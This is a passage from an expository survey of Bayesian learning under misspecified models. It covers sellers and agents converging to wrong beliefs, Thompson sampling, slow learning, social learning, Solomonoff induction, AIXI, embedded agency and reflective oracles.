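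The procedure would be much more useful if the seller sold 7 units on average at the high price, rather than 2 units. After charging only 10, the seller would expect revenue of 70 from the high price and at most 66.8 from the low one. After charging 2 at least some of the time, its best-fit hypothesis would have α = 40 and β between 3 and 3.3, so it would again expect the high price to earn more. The low price earns more under some hypotheses in its class, such as α = 36 and β = 3.5, but none of these fits best for any mix of prices. The observer can therefore eliminate the low price and conclude that the seller will eventually charge 10 in every period.

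### A patient seller that never stops experimenting

The learners so far in this section choose whatever looks best for the current period. A more patient learner might accept a lower payoff now to gain information. In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) show that doing so can prevent the learner's beliefs from converging.

The seller has two hypotheses and three prices, labeled −1, 0 and 1. The table gives average profit per unit of time, scaled to keep the numbers simple.

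| Price | Profit if demand is "strong" | Profit if demand is "weak" | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller confident in strong demand charges 1. Its actual profit is then −1.3, which is closer to the −3 predicted under weak demand than to the 1 predicted under strong demand, so it loses confidence. At a price of −1, the data favour strong demand, so the seller regains confidence in it. At a price of 0, both hypotheses predict the same profit, so the seller can't learn which is better.

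A seller that cares only about current profit charges 1 if the probability it assigns to strong demand is above 3/4, −1 if that probability is below 1/4, and 0 in between. The data at either outer price push its belief towards the middle range. Once its belief is in that range, the seller charges 0 and its belief stops changing.

A patient seller thinks that if it knew which hypothesis was true, it could earn 1 per unit of time for the rest of its life, while a price of 0 would earn it nothing. It therefore keeps charging 1 or −1 to find out. If one of its hypotheses were true, it would become confident in that hypothesis, and further experiments would no longer be useful. Here each of these prices produces evidence against the hypothesis under which it is best, so the seller never finds out, and experimenting always looks worthwhile.

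Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0 if the seller's discount rate, which measures its impatience, is above 6/σ², where σ² is the variance of the profit noise per unit of time. Below this cutoff, neither the price nor the belief ever converges. Patience makes the seller worse off in this example, because its average profit stays at −1.3 when it could have been −0.3.

Patience doesn't have this effect in every problem. Esponda and Pouzo consider a patient learner whose action frequencies converge. They assume that any hypotheses tied for best fit make the same predictions for the actions the learner keeps using. Further data from those actions then have no value to the learner, and its long-run behaviour must be an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium. The patient seller's hypotheses violate this assumption. They fit equally well if the seller charges 1 and −1 equally often,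 but they make different predictions at both prices.

### Beliefs that settle into a distribution

A learner can also experiment without planning ahead. In *Thompson sampling*, a rule from 1933, the learner draws one of its hypotheses at random each period, according to their posterior probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies this rule when all the hypotheses are wrong. The learner faces a *bandit problem*: it repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and observes only the reward of the one it chose.

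One application concerns a seller who misjudges how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose actual average sales are 15 − 2 × price, but the seller thinks they are either 12 − price or 8 − price. The noise in sales has a standard deviation of 1. The best price is 6 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second.

At a price of 6, the hypotheses predict sales of 6 and 2, and the true average is 3. The data favour the second hypothesis, whose log odds rise by 4 nats per period on average. At a price of 4, the predictions are 8 and 4 and the true average is 7, so those log odds fall by 4 nats per period on average. Dai and colleagues call this case *self-defeating* because each hypothesis leads to actions that produce evidence against it.

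The seller's belief provably never converges in this case, but its probability distribution does. Over time, the chance that the seller's probability for the first hypothesis is in any given range approaches a fixed value, regardless of the seller's prior. In the long run, this seller still spends a fixed share of its time undecided, whereas the learner with the tied coin is close to certain nearly all of the time.

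An observer can also predict how often the seller charges each price. The log odds have no long-run trend, so their rises at one price must cancel their falls at the other. The average change is 4 nats in each direction, so the seller charges each price half the time. Its average revenue is 18 at a price of 6 and 28 at a price of 4, so it earns 5 less per period on average than if it always charged 4. This loss does not shrink with more data.

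The price would settle if the seller instead overestimated how strongly demand responds to price. If one hypothesis fit better at both prices, the seller would become certain of it. Otherwise, each hypothesis would fit better at the price that would be optimal if it were true. The seller would then become certain of one of them, with early luck helping to determine which, and keep charging the corresponding price. Dai and colleagues show that both possible endings in this second case are Berk–Nash equilibria.

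Their main theorem covers any finite number of hypotheses, M. It follows the log odds of each of the first M − 1 hypotheses against the last. Let dⱼ be the list of average changes in these log odds when the learner takes the action that hypothesis j recommends. Under Thompson sampling, the overall average change is

average change = Σ (posterior probability of j × dⱼ).

Suppose these changes balance at some belief π\* that gives every hypothesis positive probability. The average change is then G(π − π\*), where π and π\* are vectors of the probabilities of the first M − 1 hypotheses and the matrix G has columns dⱼ − d_M. The theorem uses the symmetric part of G, ½(G + Gᵀ), and requires the noise to be small compared with the average changes.

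- If the symmetric part is negative definite, the average changes tend to restore the balance. The belief then has a unique long-run distribution, and every hypothesis remains in play.
- If it is positive definite, they tend to upset the balance. The probability of at least one hypothesis then goes to zero, and which hypotheses survive generally depends on chance.

For the seller with prices of 4 and 6, G is the single number −4 − 4 = −8, so the first case applies. The example is too noisy to meet the theorem's condition, but a separate theorem for two hypotheses covers it without that condition.

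If no belief balances the changes, the posterior always moves towards eliminating some hypotheses. The same analysis then applies to the remaining hypotheses, and beliefs about them may settle into a long-run distribution. A balance among all the hypotheses is unlikely in a large class. If the entries of the dⱼ were independent random draws from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, the probability of such a balance would be 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten hypotheses.

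These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and some problems satisfy neither. Dai and colleagues also leave open what happens with a continuum of hypotheses, which allowed Nyarko's seller to settle on a compromise belief.

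## A small error that leads to certainty in the wrong answer

The overconfident worker started with a large error about its ability and ended up with a large error about the return to effort. If it had believed its ability was 1.01 instead of 2, it would have settled on a return of 0.995, close to the true value of 1. Esponda and Pouzo show that this worker's equilibria converge to the correct choice as its overconfidence shrinks to zero.

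*Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) analyses a seller who gets the slope of its demand curve slightly wrong. Suppose average sales are 10 − price, but the seller assumes they are an unknown intercept minus 1.1 × price. Its estimate of the intercept converges to 10.48, and its price converges to 4.76 instead of the ideal 5.

For these two learners, a nearly correct hypothesis class is almost as good as a correct one. But Frick and colleagues also describe learners that would find the truth with a correct model but become certain of something false after an arbitrarily small change to that model.

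### An agent that economises on feedback

An agent wants to know its own ability, which is either 0.2 or 0.4. The true value is 0.2. Each period it chooses how much effort to spend on getting feedback, which is either good news or bad news:

probability of good news = effort × ability + base rate.

The true base rate is 0.31, but the agent is certain it is 0.30, so it credits its ability for a little of the good news it would have received anyway.

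| Effort | True chance of good news | Chance if ability is 0.2 | Chance if ability is 0.4 | Average change in log odds of 0.4 (nats per signal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | +0.00023 |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.304 | +0.00009 |

The true hypothesis, 0.2, always gives a forecast that is 0.01 too low. The false hypothesis sets ability too high, which counteracts the base rate being too low. At an effort of 0.05 these two errors cancel, and below that level both forecasts are too low but the false hypothesis gives the closer one. The data favour the true hypothesis only when effort is above about 0.1.

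For forecasts this close to the truth, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error. The advantage of the false hypothesis is therefore proportional to

0.01² − (0.2 × effort − 0.01)² = 0.004 × effort − 0.04 × effort².

The first term comes from the agent's error about the base rate, and the second from the real difference between the two abilities. As effort falls, the second term shrinks faster than the first. If the error were d instead of 0.01, the data would favour the false hypothesis once effort fell below about 10d. A smaller error lowers this threshold, but it stays above zero as long as there is any error.

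Effort does fall that low, because feedback is valuable only if it might change the agent's mind. Its value goes to zero as the agent approaches certainty, so if effort carries any penalty, the agent chooses less and less of it. Frick and colleagues call this *slow learning*. Suppose, for example, that the agent's loss is the squared error of its ability estimate plus a penalty proportional to the cube of its effort, scaled so that the agent chooses an effort of 0.5 at even odds. Its effort then drops below 0.1 once it is more than about 88% sure of either ability.

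When the agent gives even odds to the truth and 0.4, its data favour the truth. Once it is nearly sure of the truth, it cuts its effort, and the resulting weak feedback favours 0.4 and lowers its confidence. Its belief in the truth hovers around 88% until a run of good news makes it nearly sure of 0.4 instead. Its effort is low there too, so the feedback still favours 0.4 and now reinforces the agent's belief.

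Frick and colleagues prove that if the assumed base rate is too low, the agent becomes certain, with probability one, that it has the highest ability it considers possible, whatever its true ability. If the assumed base rate is too high, it becomes certain of the lowest. The theorem applies when an agent with the right base rate would learn the truth, which requires that gathering a small amount of information reduce the agent's payoff very little. This condition holds if the reduction is proportional to effort raised to a power above two. If the reduction is simply proportional to effort, an agent could stop gathering information while still unsure.

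The agent's beliefs may take a very long time to approach their limit. With the costs in this example, an agent needs about five million signals to go from 99% to 99.9% sure of the wrong ability. An agent that starts 99.9% sure of the right ability takes about as long to drop to 99%.

If feedback were free, the agent would always choose the maximum effort. With a maximum of 0.5, the data would favour the truth by 0.016 nats per signal whatever the agent believed, so it would learn its ability despite its mistake. It could underrate the base rate by up to about 0.05 and still learn its ability.

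### A finer comparison than KL divergence

An agent that is certain of its ability makes no effort, and both hypotheses then predict good news 30% of the time. They tie for best fit, so certainty of either one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. We therefore can't tell from the KL divergence at the equilibria that one is stable and the other is not.

Frick and colleagues introduce an order for comparing the accuracy of hypotheses. Hypothesis A *q-dominates* hypothesis B at a given belief if

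average under the truth of (B's probability for the signal ÷ A's probability for it)^q ≤ 1,

where q is a number above zero. The dominance is strict if the average is below one. Strict q-dominance implies that A has the smaller KL divergence. Conversely, if A has the smaller divergence at some belief, it strictly q-dominates B there for every small enough q. What the order adds is the demand that a single q work across a whole range of beliefs.

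The power is needed because a ratio can rise on average even when its logarithm falls on average. At an effort of 0.08, the hypothesis 0.4 fits slightly better than 0.2. But the ratio of 0.2's probability to 0.4's averages 1.0004, because the average gives more weight to upward moves than the logarithm does. Raising the ratio to the power 0.2 reduces that extra weight and brings the average just below one.

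Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior odds of B against A by this ratio. So if A q-dominates B throughout some range of beliefs, then while the belief stays in that range, the odds raised to the power q are a *supermartingale*, meaning that their expected next value is no higher than their present one. The expectation is taken under the true process, so an observer can rely on it. If A is the truth, q = 1 works at every belief, and the odds against the truth are a martingale under the true process. This generally fails for a misspecified learner, but q-dominance over part of the range is enough for two classical results to apply there. A supermartingale that never goes below zero converges with probability one, and the probability that it ever reaches K times its starting value is at most 1/K.

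In the example, effort is below 0.05 once the agent is more than 92% sure of 0.4, and q = 1 works throughout that range. An agent that starts 99.9% sure puts the odds against 0.4 at about 0.001. Those odds would have to rise 87-fold before its confidence fell to 92%, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/87, or about 1.2%. If it never happens, the odds converge, and their limit must be zero, because at any limit above zero the agent would still be making some effort and each signal would still move the odds. The agent therefore becomes certain of 0.4.

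The same argument shows that certainty of the truth is unstable. Near that certainty, the odds of 0.2 against 0.4 are very high, but the data favour 0.4 and a power of the odds is a supermartingale. This power must converge to a finite number, so the odds can't grow without limit. They can't settle at a finite number either, so the belief eventually leaves the neighbourhood.

A supermartingale built from KL divergence alone would be the logarithm of the odds, which has no lower bound, so neither classical result applies to it. Frick and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has the smaller KL divergence at every belief near certainty in that hypothesis, but the learner still moves away from that certainty with probability one.

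### Local and global criteria

Their general result for a single hypothesis compares it with its rivals only at beliefs near certainty. Certainty of a hypothesis is *locally stable* if, for some q, that hypothesis strictly q-dominates every other at all beliefs close to certainty of it. For any probability below one, a learner that starts close enough to certainty then converges to it with at least that probability. Certainty is *unstable* if, for some q, a rival strictly q-dominates the hypothesis at all those nearby beliefs. Neither condition requires strict dominance at certainty, so both apply to slow learners. When learning isn't slow, comparing KL divergences is often enough. With finitely many hypotheses, certainty of one is locally stable if that hypothesis fits the data generated under that certainty strictly better than every other.

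Frick and colleagues give two ways to show that a learner ends up certain of one hypothesis from any starting belief that rules nothing out. One is to delete every hypothesis that has a higher KL divergence than some other hypothesis at every belief, then repeat the comparison using only beliefs over the remaining hypotheses. If only one hypothesis is left at the end, the learner converges to it with probability one. This method works for the seller with the wrong slope and for the overconfident worker.

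The agent with costly feedback needs another method, because the data favour 0.2 at some beliefs and 0.4 at others. The observer ranks the hypotheses and checks two conditions. Near certainty of any hypothesis, higher-ranked hypotheses must strictly q-dominate lower-ranked ones. At every undecided belief, each hypothesis except the lowest must have some possible signal that favours it over all those ranked below it. The learner then moves away from near certainty of any hypothesis but the top-ranked one, and it always has another chance of reaching that one, so it eventually stays there. With three or more hypotheses, it matters that the same ranking is used everywhere, because the learner might otherwise cycle forever between two unstable hypotheses.

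These theorems have conditions:

- The main versions assume finitely many hypotheses, and signals whose probabilities depend on the past only through the learner's current belief.
- Every hypothesis must allow every signal that can occur, and the likelihood ratios must not have heavy tails.
- Signal probabilities and likelihood ratios must vary continuously with belief near certainty. For the global results, they must do so at every belief.

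The elimination method works unchanged for infinite classes that are closed and bounded, but the simple KL test for local stability does not, as the example of learners who misread the effect of their own spending showed. None of the criteria covers a learner that remains undecided in the limit.

### Learning from other people's choices

Slow learning is common when people learn from one another. Frick and colleagues consider people who decide in turn whether to adopt a new product. Each person has a private signal about the product's safety and sees all earlier decisions. Attitudes to risk vary, and some people would adopt the product whatever the evidence, while others would always refuse it. As the record of decisions becomes more convincing, people rely on it more and on their own signals less, so each new decision reveals less.

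If people know how attitudes to risk are distributed, they learn the product's true safety. If they even slightly underestimate how much risk others will take, they see more adoptions than they expected and attribute the extra adoptions to safety. They become certain that the product has the highest safety level they consider possible, however safe it actually is. If they underestimate how much attitudes vary, their beliefs may cycle forever.

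*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) had already found a similar failure without slow learning. In its model, each person receives one private signal at the start and then, every period, observes the choice of another person picked at random. The unknown state can take any value in an interval.

Suppose that a product's safety lies between 0 and 1, and that if everyone were certain it was s, a share 1 − s of people would refuse the product. People's estimate of that share is off by at most one percentage point. It is slightly too low when s is above 0.3, slightly too high when s is below 0.3, and exact at 0.3. If everyone became certain that safety was 0.5, they would expect 49% to refuse but see 50% refuse, and would lower their estimate of safety. If they became certain it was 0.2, they would see fewer refusals than expected and raise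 it. Expected and actual refusals agree only at 0.3, so beliefs end up there.

This calculation doesn't include the true safety level, because people receive their own signals only at the start, and later evidence depends on safety only through what other people believe. Frick and colleagues prove that, for any state, an arbitrarily small misperception can make everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth. Other misperceptions divide the possible states into finitely many intervals, and people become certain of the same state for every true state within an interval.

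In this model, a finite list of states protects against small errors. For any such list, misperceptions below some threshold do no harm, but the threshold shrinks to zero as the list gets finer. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or consumer agency might therefore do better to release vague information. A finite list does not protect the people who decide one after another, because slow learning makes all the states fit almost equally well when people are nearly certain.

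### What keeps a small error small

Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser proved a reassuring result in 2021 for learners with two hypotheses, including groups whose members have different models. As Frick and colleagues describe it, learners who would find the truth with correct models also find it with models close enough to correct. Bohren and Hauser assume that informative data keep arriving; in their social setting, a small share of people always act on their private information alone.

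The two groups of results differ in how strongly new data favour the truth once the learner is nearly certain. If a correctly specified learner's data always favour the truth by at least some fixed number of nats per observation, a small enough error in the model cannot reverse that advantage. If the advantage shrinks to zero as the learner approaches certainty, any fixed error eventually outweighs it.

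Information that the agent receives without effort can keep the advantage from vanishing. In the feedback example, suppose the agent received as much information without effort as an effort of 0.1 normally produces. The data would then nearly always favour its true ability, and slightly more effortless information would make them always do so. Frick and colleagues show that a smaller amount protects only against smaller errors. They suggest that extra public signals, or preventing some people from seeing what others chose, could make learning more robust, depending on how large people's errors are.

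### Players who misjudge each other

A steady flow of informative data is not always enough. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, study two people who work on a joint project and each choose how much to shirk. Average output is

ability of the team − θ × total shirking,

where θ is unknown, lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and is truly 0.8. Both see the output, which includes noise, but neither sees how much the other shirks. Each player's best amount of shirking is 1 minus their estimate of θ.

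One of two players on a team slightly overrates the team's ability, and each player assumes the other shares their view. Both are therefore wrong about what the other believes, which is called *higher-order misspecification*. This does little harm at first because their views are almost the same.

Suppose that noise has moved the first player's estimate of θ to 0.82 and the second's to 0.78. They shirk by 0.18 and 0.22, so total shirking is 0.40, which reduces output by 0.32 units on average. The first player thinks that both shirk by 0.18, for a total of 0.36, so the loss implies a θ of 0.32/0.36, or about 0.89. The second player thinks that both shirk by 0.22, for a total of 0.44, which implies a θ of about 0.73. These figures leave out the tiny error about ability. The first player's estimate therefore rises and the second's falls, and as the estimates move apart, each player misjudges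 the other's shirking more.

If both estimates were 0.82, the players would guess each other's shirking correctly and the data would point to 0.8, so the shared error would shrink. When both players have the same small misperception of the team's ability, they always agree and reach a nearly correct belief. When their views of the team's ability differ at all, noise pushes their estimates apart and the gap grows until one player ends at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. The probability that they converge to the nearly correct belief is then zero.

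The prediction that beliefs end up at those extremes is less secure than the prediction that they move away from the truth. At the extremes, output averages 0.14 below what one player expects and 0.10 above what the other expects, so the players would eventually find a problem if they checked their forecasts. Murooka and Yamamoto think that players might then revise their models, and they put more weight on the result that beliefs cannot stay near the truth.

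The nearly correct belief is still an equilibrium in this model, and a small misperception moves it only slightly, but the learning process no longer leads there. The failure also requires the mistake about the other player. In a similar problem about pollution, *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* finds that a little optimism does little harm when both players know about it. The August 2026 revision of Murooka and Yamamoto's paper claims the result for "a class of games", so it may not hold for all strategic learning.

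A recent result about reputation is similar. In the standard theory, a patient firm can profit when its customers suspect that it might be committed to behaving in one fixed way. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) lets the customers also be unsure what produces the signals they see. If they are even slightly, and wrongly, sceptical that commitment explains those signals, the firm can lose the whole benefit of its reputation.

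### A misreading that spreads

In all these examples, the learners don't share their wrong assumptions. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), people share their interpretations of the evidence as well as their conclusions. A person's interpretation is how probable they think each observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. Every period, people average their contacts' interpretations, pool the beliefs of their contacts in a possibly different network, and then apply Bayes' rule to their own new data.

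The interpretations converge to a single shared one, which is closest to those of the people with the most influence over interpretation. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis that, under this shared interpretation, best fits everyone's data, with each person's data weighted by their influence over beliefs. This result has the same form as Berk's theorem, except that what the hypotheses predict now depends on the interpretation people reached through conversation.

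Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides illustrate this with two communities in which 70% of people have had a vaccine. In both, 40% of severe cases are among the vaccinated, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. The first community expects 30% of severe cases to be among the vaccinated if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't. The second expects 5% and 80%. On its own, the first community would correctly conclude that the vaccine works, and the second would conclude that it doesn't.

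Suppose the first community has 90% of the influence over beliefs and the second has 90% of the influence over interpretations. If they share only beliefs, both become certain that the vaccine works. If they also share interpretations, the log odds that it works fall by about 0.12 nats per period, so even odds become 1000 to 1 against in under 60 periods. The first community still leads opinion, but it now judges its own data by the second's standard. Swapping the two kinds of influence reverses the result, so sharing interpretations corrects a population that would otherwise have been wrong.

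Sharing interpretations can do harm even when everyone starts with an accurate reading of their own data. Suppose the vaccine works in both communities, but vaccinated people make up 50% of severe cases in one and 5% in the other. Each community expects exactly its own figure from a vaccine that works, so no single standard fits both. If the second community has the most influence over interpretations and the first over beliefs, both conclude that the vaccine does not work. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that when all the initial readings are accurate, sharing interpretations never leads a population to a truth it would have missed by sharing beliefs alone.

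Like a single learner's confidence, the population's fast, unanimous agreement doesn't show that its belief is right. However, the model assumes that people never revise an interpretation in light of the data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides note that if people did, they might correct some misreadings.

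## A predictor that is part of the world it predicts

An obvious remedy for misspecification is to use a hypothesis class so wide that it is very unlikely to exclude the truth. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a class consisting of every process a computer program can simulate, including random processes. *Solomonoff induction* gives each process a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, and forecasts with the weighted mixture.

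Simple processes get more weight than complicated ones, but each gets some. (Program lengths depend on the programming language, though switching languages changes them all by at most a fixed number of bits.)

If the true process is in the class, the log-loss bound from the coin examples applies, with K × ln 2 as the logarithm of one over the prior weight. Averaging over the true process turns it into a convergence theorem:

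Σ over all observations of expected KL(true forecast ‖ mixture's forecast) ≤ K × ln 2.

For a process with a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is 69.3 nats. With binary data, any forecast that is off by 0.1 or more has a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,500, even over an infinite sequence. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that the mixture's forecasts of the entire future also merge with the true ones. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that these results hold even if the process changes over time, including when the data come from other agents that are learning.

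### Why the predictor is outside its own class

For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run the predictor, read its forecast for the next bit and print whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. The printed sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least ln 2 (about 0.69) nats on every bit. Solomonoff's mixture has a finite total loss on any computable sequence, so no program can calculate its forecasts.

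Solomonoff's full class is slightly wider than the computable processes. It includes any process whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. The mixture itself belongs to this class. But an agent that uses the mixture to choose actions has to compare their values, and this comparison puts the agent outside the class. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter in 2000 that plans using a mixture over environments. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI is not in its own class, so an environment that contains another AIXI isn't either. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply when two AIXI agents interact.

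The log-loss bound still holds in such a world, but it may guarantee very little. Suppose a device reads the mixture's forecasts and always prints the less likely bit. The mixture loses at least 0.69 nats on every bit. It still does as well as any computable predictor, to within a constant, but only because none of them beats random guessing on these bits by more than a fixed total amount.

### Demski and Garrabrant's argument

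*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from size alone. An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the environment. A complete model of the environment would have to include the agent in full detail, and therefore the model itself. So the agent can't hold any complete hypothesis about its world, including the true one.

Self-reference is another obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to contradict it. A larger sheet of paper would not help, because the builders would contradict any map they saw.

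In their account, the log-loss bound relative to each hypothesis survives. They list what can go wrong beyond it when no hypothesis is true:

- the posterior can oscillate forever, as it did for the coin with two tied hypotheses;
- probabilities may be miscalibrated, like the 95% intervals that contained the true mean only 67% of the time;
- estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad;
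- estimates of hidden variables may be bad, like the overconfident worker's estimate of the return to effort;
- the learner may misidentify what causes what.

None of these failures is inevitable. The learner with the wrong noise level, for example, still found the right mean. But an embedded agent can't rely on realizability to rule them out, so one has to examine the agent's particular errors.

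Guarantees about actions are weaker than guarantees about forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant know of two optimality results for AIXI, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward when the environment is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, which is true almost by definition. The second is that a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment in its hypothesis class.

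Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theoretical model can be useful even if nobody can run it. They object that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than its environment. Treating it as an idealisation for real agents to approximate therefore leaves out the problems that come from being smaller than the environment. They don't conclude that nothing about AIXI carries over to real agents, and that conclusion seems too strong to me.

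 They grant that it describes the part of realistic reasoning that is close to Bayesian updating over a nearly adequate class.

An agent might also have a hypothesis that gives the exact laws and starting state of its world, but be unable to work out what they imply. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the data, so this hypothesis would be useless in practice. Logical induction, the subject of the next section, addresses this problem.

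### Players who predict each other

Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to its beliefs. If each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (the "grain of truth" condition), the players learn to predict the course of play, and their behaviour approaches an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

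The assumption is hard to satisfy because the others' strategies are also best responses to beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which it holds. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. The players consider only strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever.

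Once anyone has defected, every hypothesis implies that the other player will keep defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This strategy is of the same kind as the hypotheses, so the class contains the best responses to itself. The players end up either cooperating or defecting forever.

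Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. Suppose both players are defecting and one thinks the other might be playing tit for tat. It could test this by cooperating for two rounds, since tit for tat would not respond until the second. Suppose also that each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the guess is wrong, the player loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units. If it is right, the player loses 1 unit in the first round and then gains 2 extra units in every later round, worth 18 in total, for a net gain of 17. Testing therefore has a higher expected payoff than constant defection when the probability of tit for tat exceeds 1.9/18.9, or about 10%. But no strategy in the class defects first and later cooperates unprompted, so the other player assigned this behaviour zero probability.

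Meulemans and colleagues describe how adding the missing strategy to the other player's class changes that player's beliefs and hence its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's class. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class at which this process stops. Several theorems identify combinations of natural properties that no such class can have. Demski and Garrabrant note that a single learner can at least assume realizability without contradiction, whereas for players the assumption may be inconsistent. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, two players can't both predict each other better than chance and both use those predictions to win.

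### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. This one takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p. The program may consult the oracle too.

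Such self-reference would normally produce a contradiction. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A definite "yes" makes it output 0 and a definite "no" makes it output 1, so both answers are false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1.

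The hypothesis class now consists of all programs that can consult the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that it contains both the mixture over the class and an optimal agent that plans with this mixture. To choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (value of the first action − value of the second),

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and so may the agent. The class therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same power, which AIXI's class did not.

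No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can print guesses at each answer that converge to the right one. The program searches through tables of approximate answers to the first k questions, and runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check for inconsistencies. If there is no consistent way to extend a table, the search backtracks. It revises each answer only finitely often before the guesses converge, but there is no way to tell when they are close enough.

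### What the oracle guarantees

Leike and colleagues treated convergence for players who know the game as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They supply one, showing that Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the oracle class converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game, even when the equilibrium requires random play. They also extend the oracle from two symbols to any finite number and show that the results remain limit-computable.

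If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where the first player wins a round if both choose the same side of a coin and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a prior that gives a high probability to earning nothing ever again if it deviates, so neither tries. Their forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, but they never test their beliefs about what would happen if they deviated. They are stuck in the same way as the central bank that never pegged its currency, even though the truth is in the players' hypothesis class.

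Thompson sampling avoids this trap because its randomness makes the players explore. Leike and colleagues show that with some limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to one in every computable game, for any ε > 0. The proofs of their multi-agent results are in a thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rather than in the paper.

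That guarantee has two limits. It covers only the situations the players reach, so they may still respond badly in others. It also compares a player with the best it could do from its present position. Meulemans and colleagues point out that exploration can do permanent damage, and that an agent that can no longer affect anything is optimal by this standard, whatever it does.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

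AIXI predicts its environment and treats its own actions as choices made from outside that environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose an agent whose hypotheses, called "universes", assign probabilities to both its actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after each action and each observation.

Their convergence theorem requires that, for some constant c above zero,

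mixture's probability of a history ≥ c × its true probability, for every possible history.

The agent's forecasts of the entire future, including its own behaviour, then merge with the truth with probability one under the true process. The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem directly, so the result depends entirely on the assumption. The assumption is unusual because the true process depends on the prior. A different prior makes the agent act differently, and its actions are part of the universe it predicts.

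Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can satisfy the assumption. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose oracle answers questions about the mixture's own forecasts instead of about individual programs, and doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever. But with this alternative, all agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so agents can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead.

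A physical agent could meet the assumption for a narrow class, such as the simple strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, but not for every computable universe. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence on which it loses at least 0.69 nats per bit forever, so its forecasts never merge with the truth. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are incomputable and that practical approximations will probably violate the assumption. How much worse the forecasts would then become is an open question. Their agents also all consult the same oracle, which in effect supplies a consistent set of mutual predictions in advance, while independently built agents would have no such shared source.

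Even with the assumption, accurate forecasts don't ensure good actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic behaviour, some beliefs make that behaviour optimal and are never contradicted by what happens. They also show that agents that use a Solomonoff prior and plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to the best response to their own beliefs, at least for some choices of the programming language used to define the prior.

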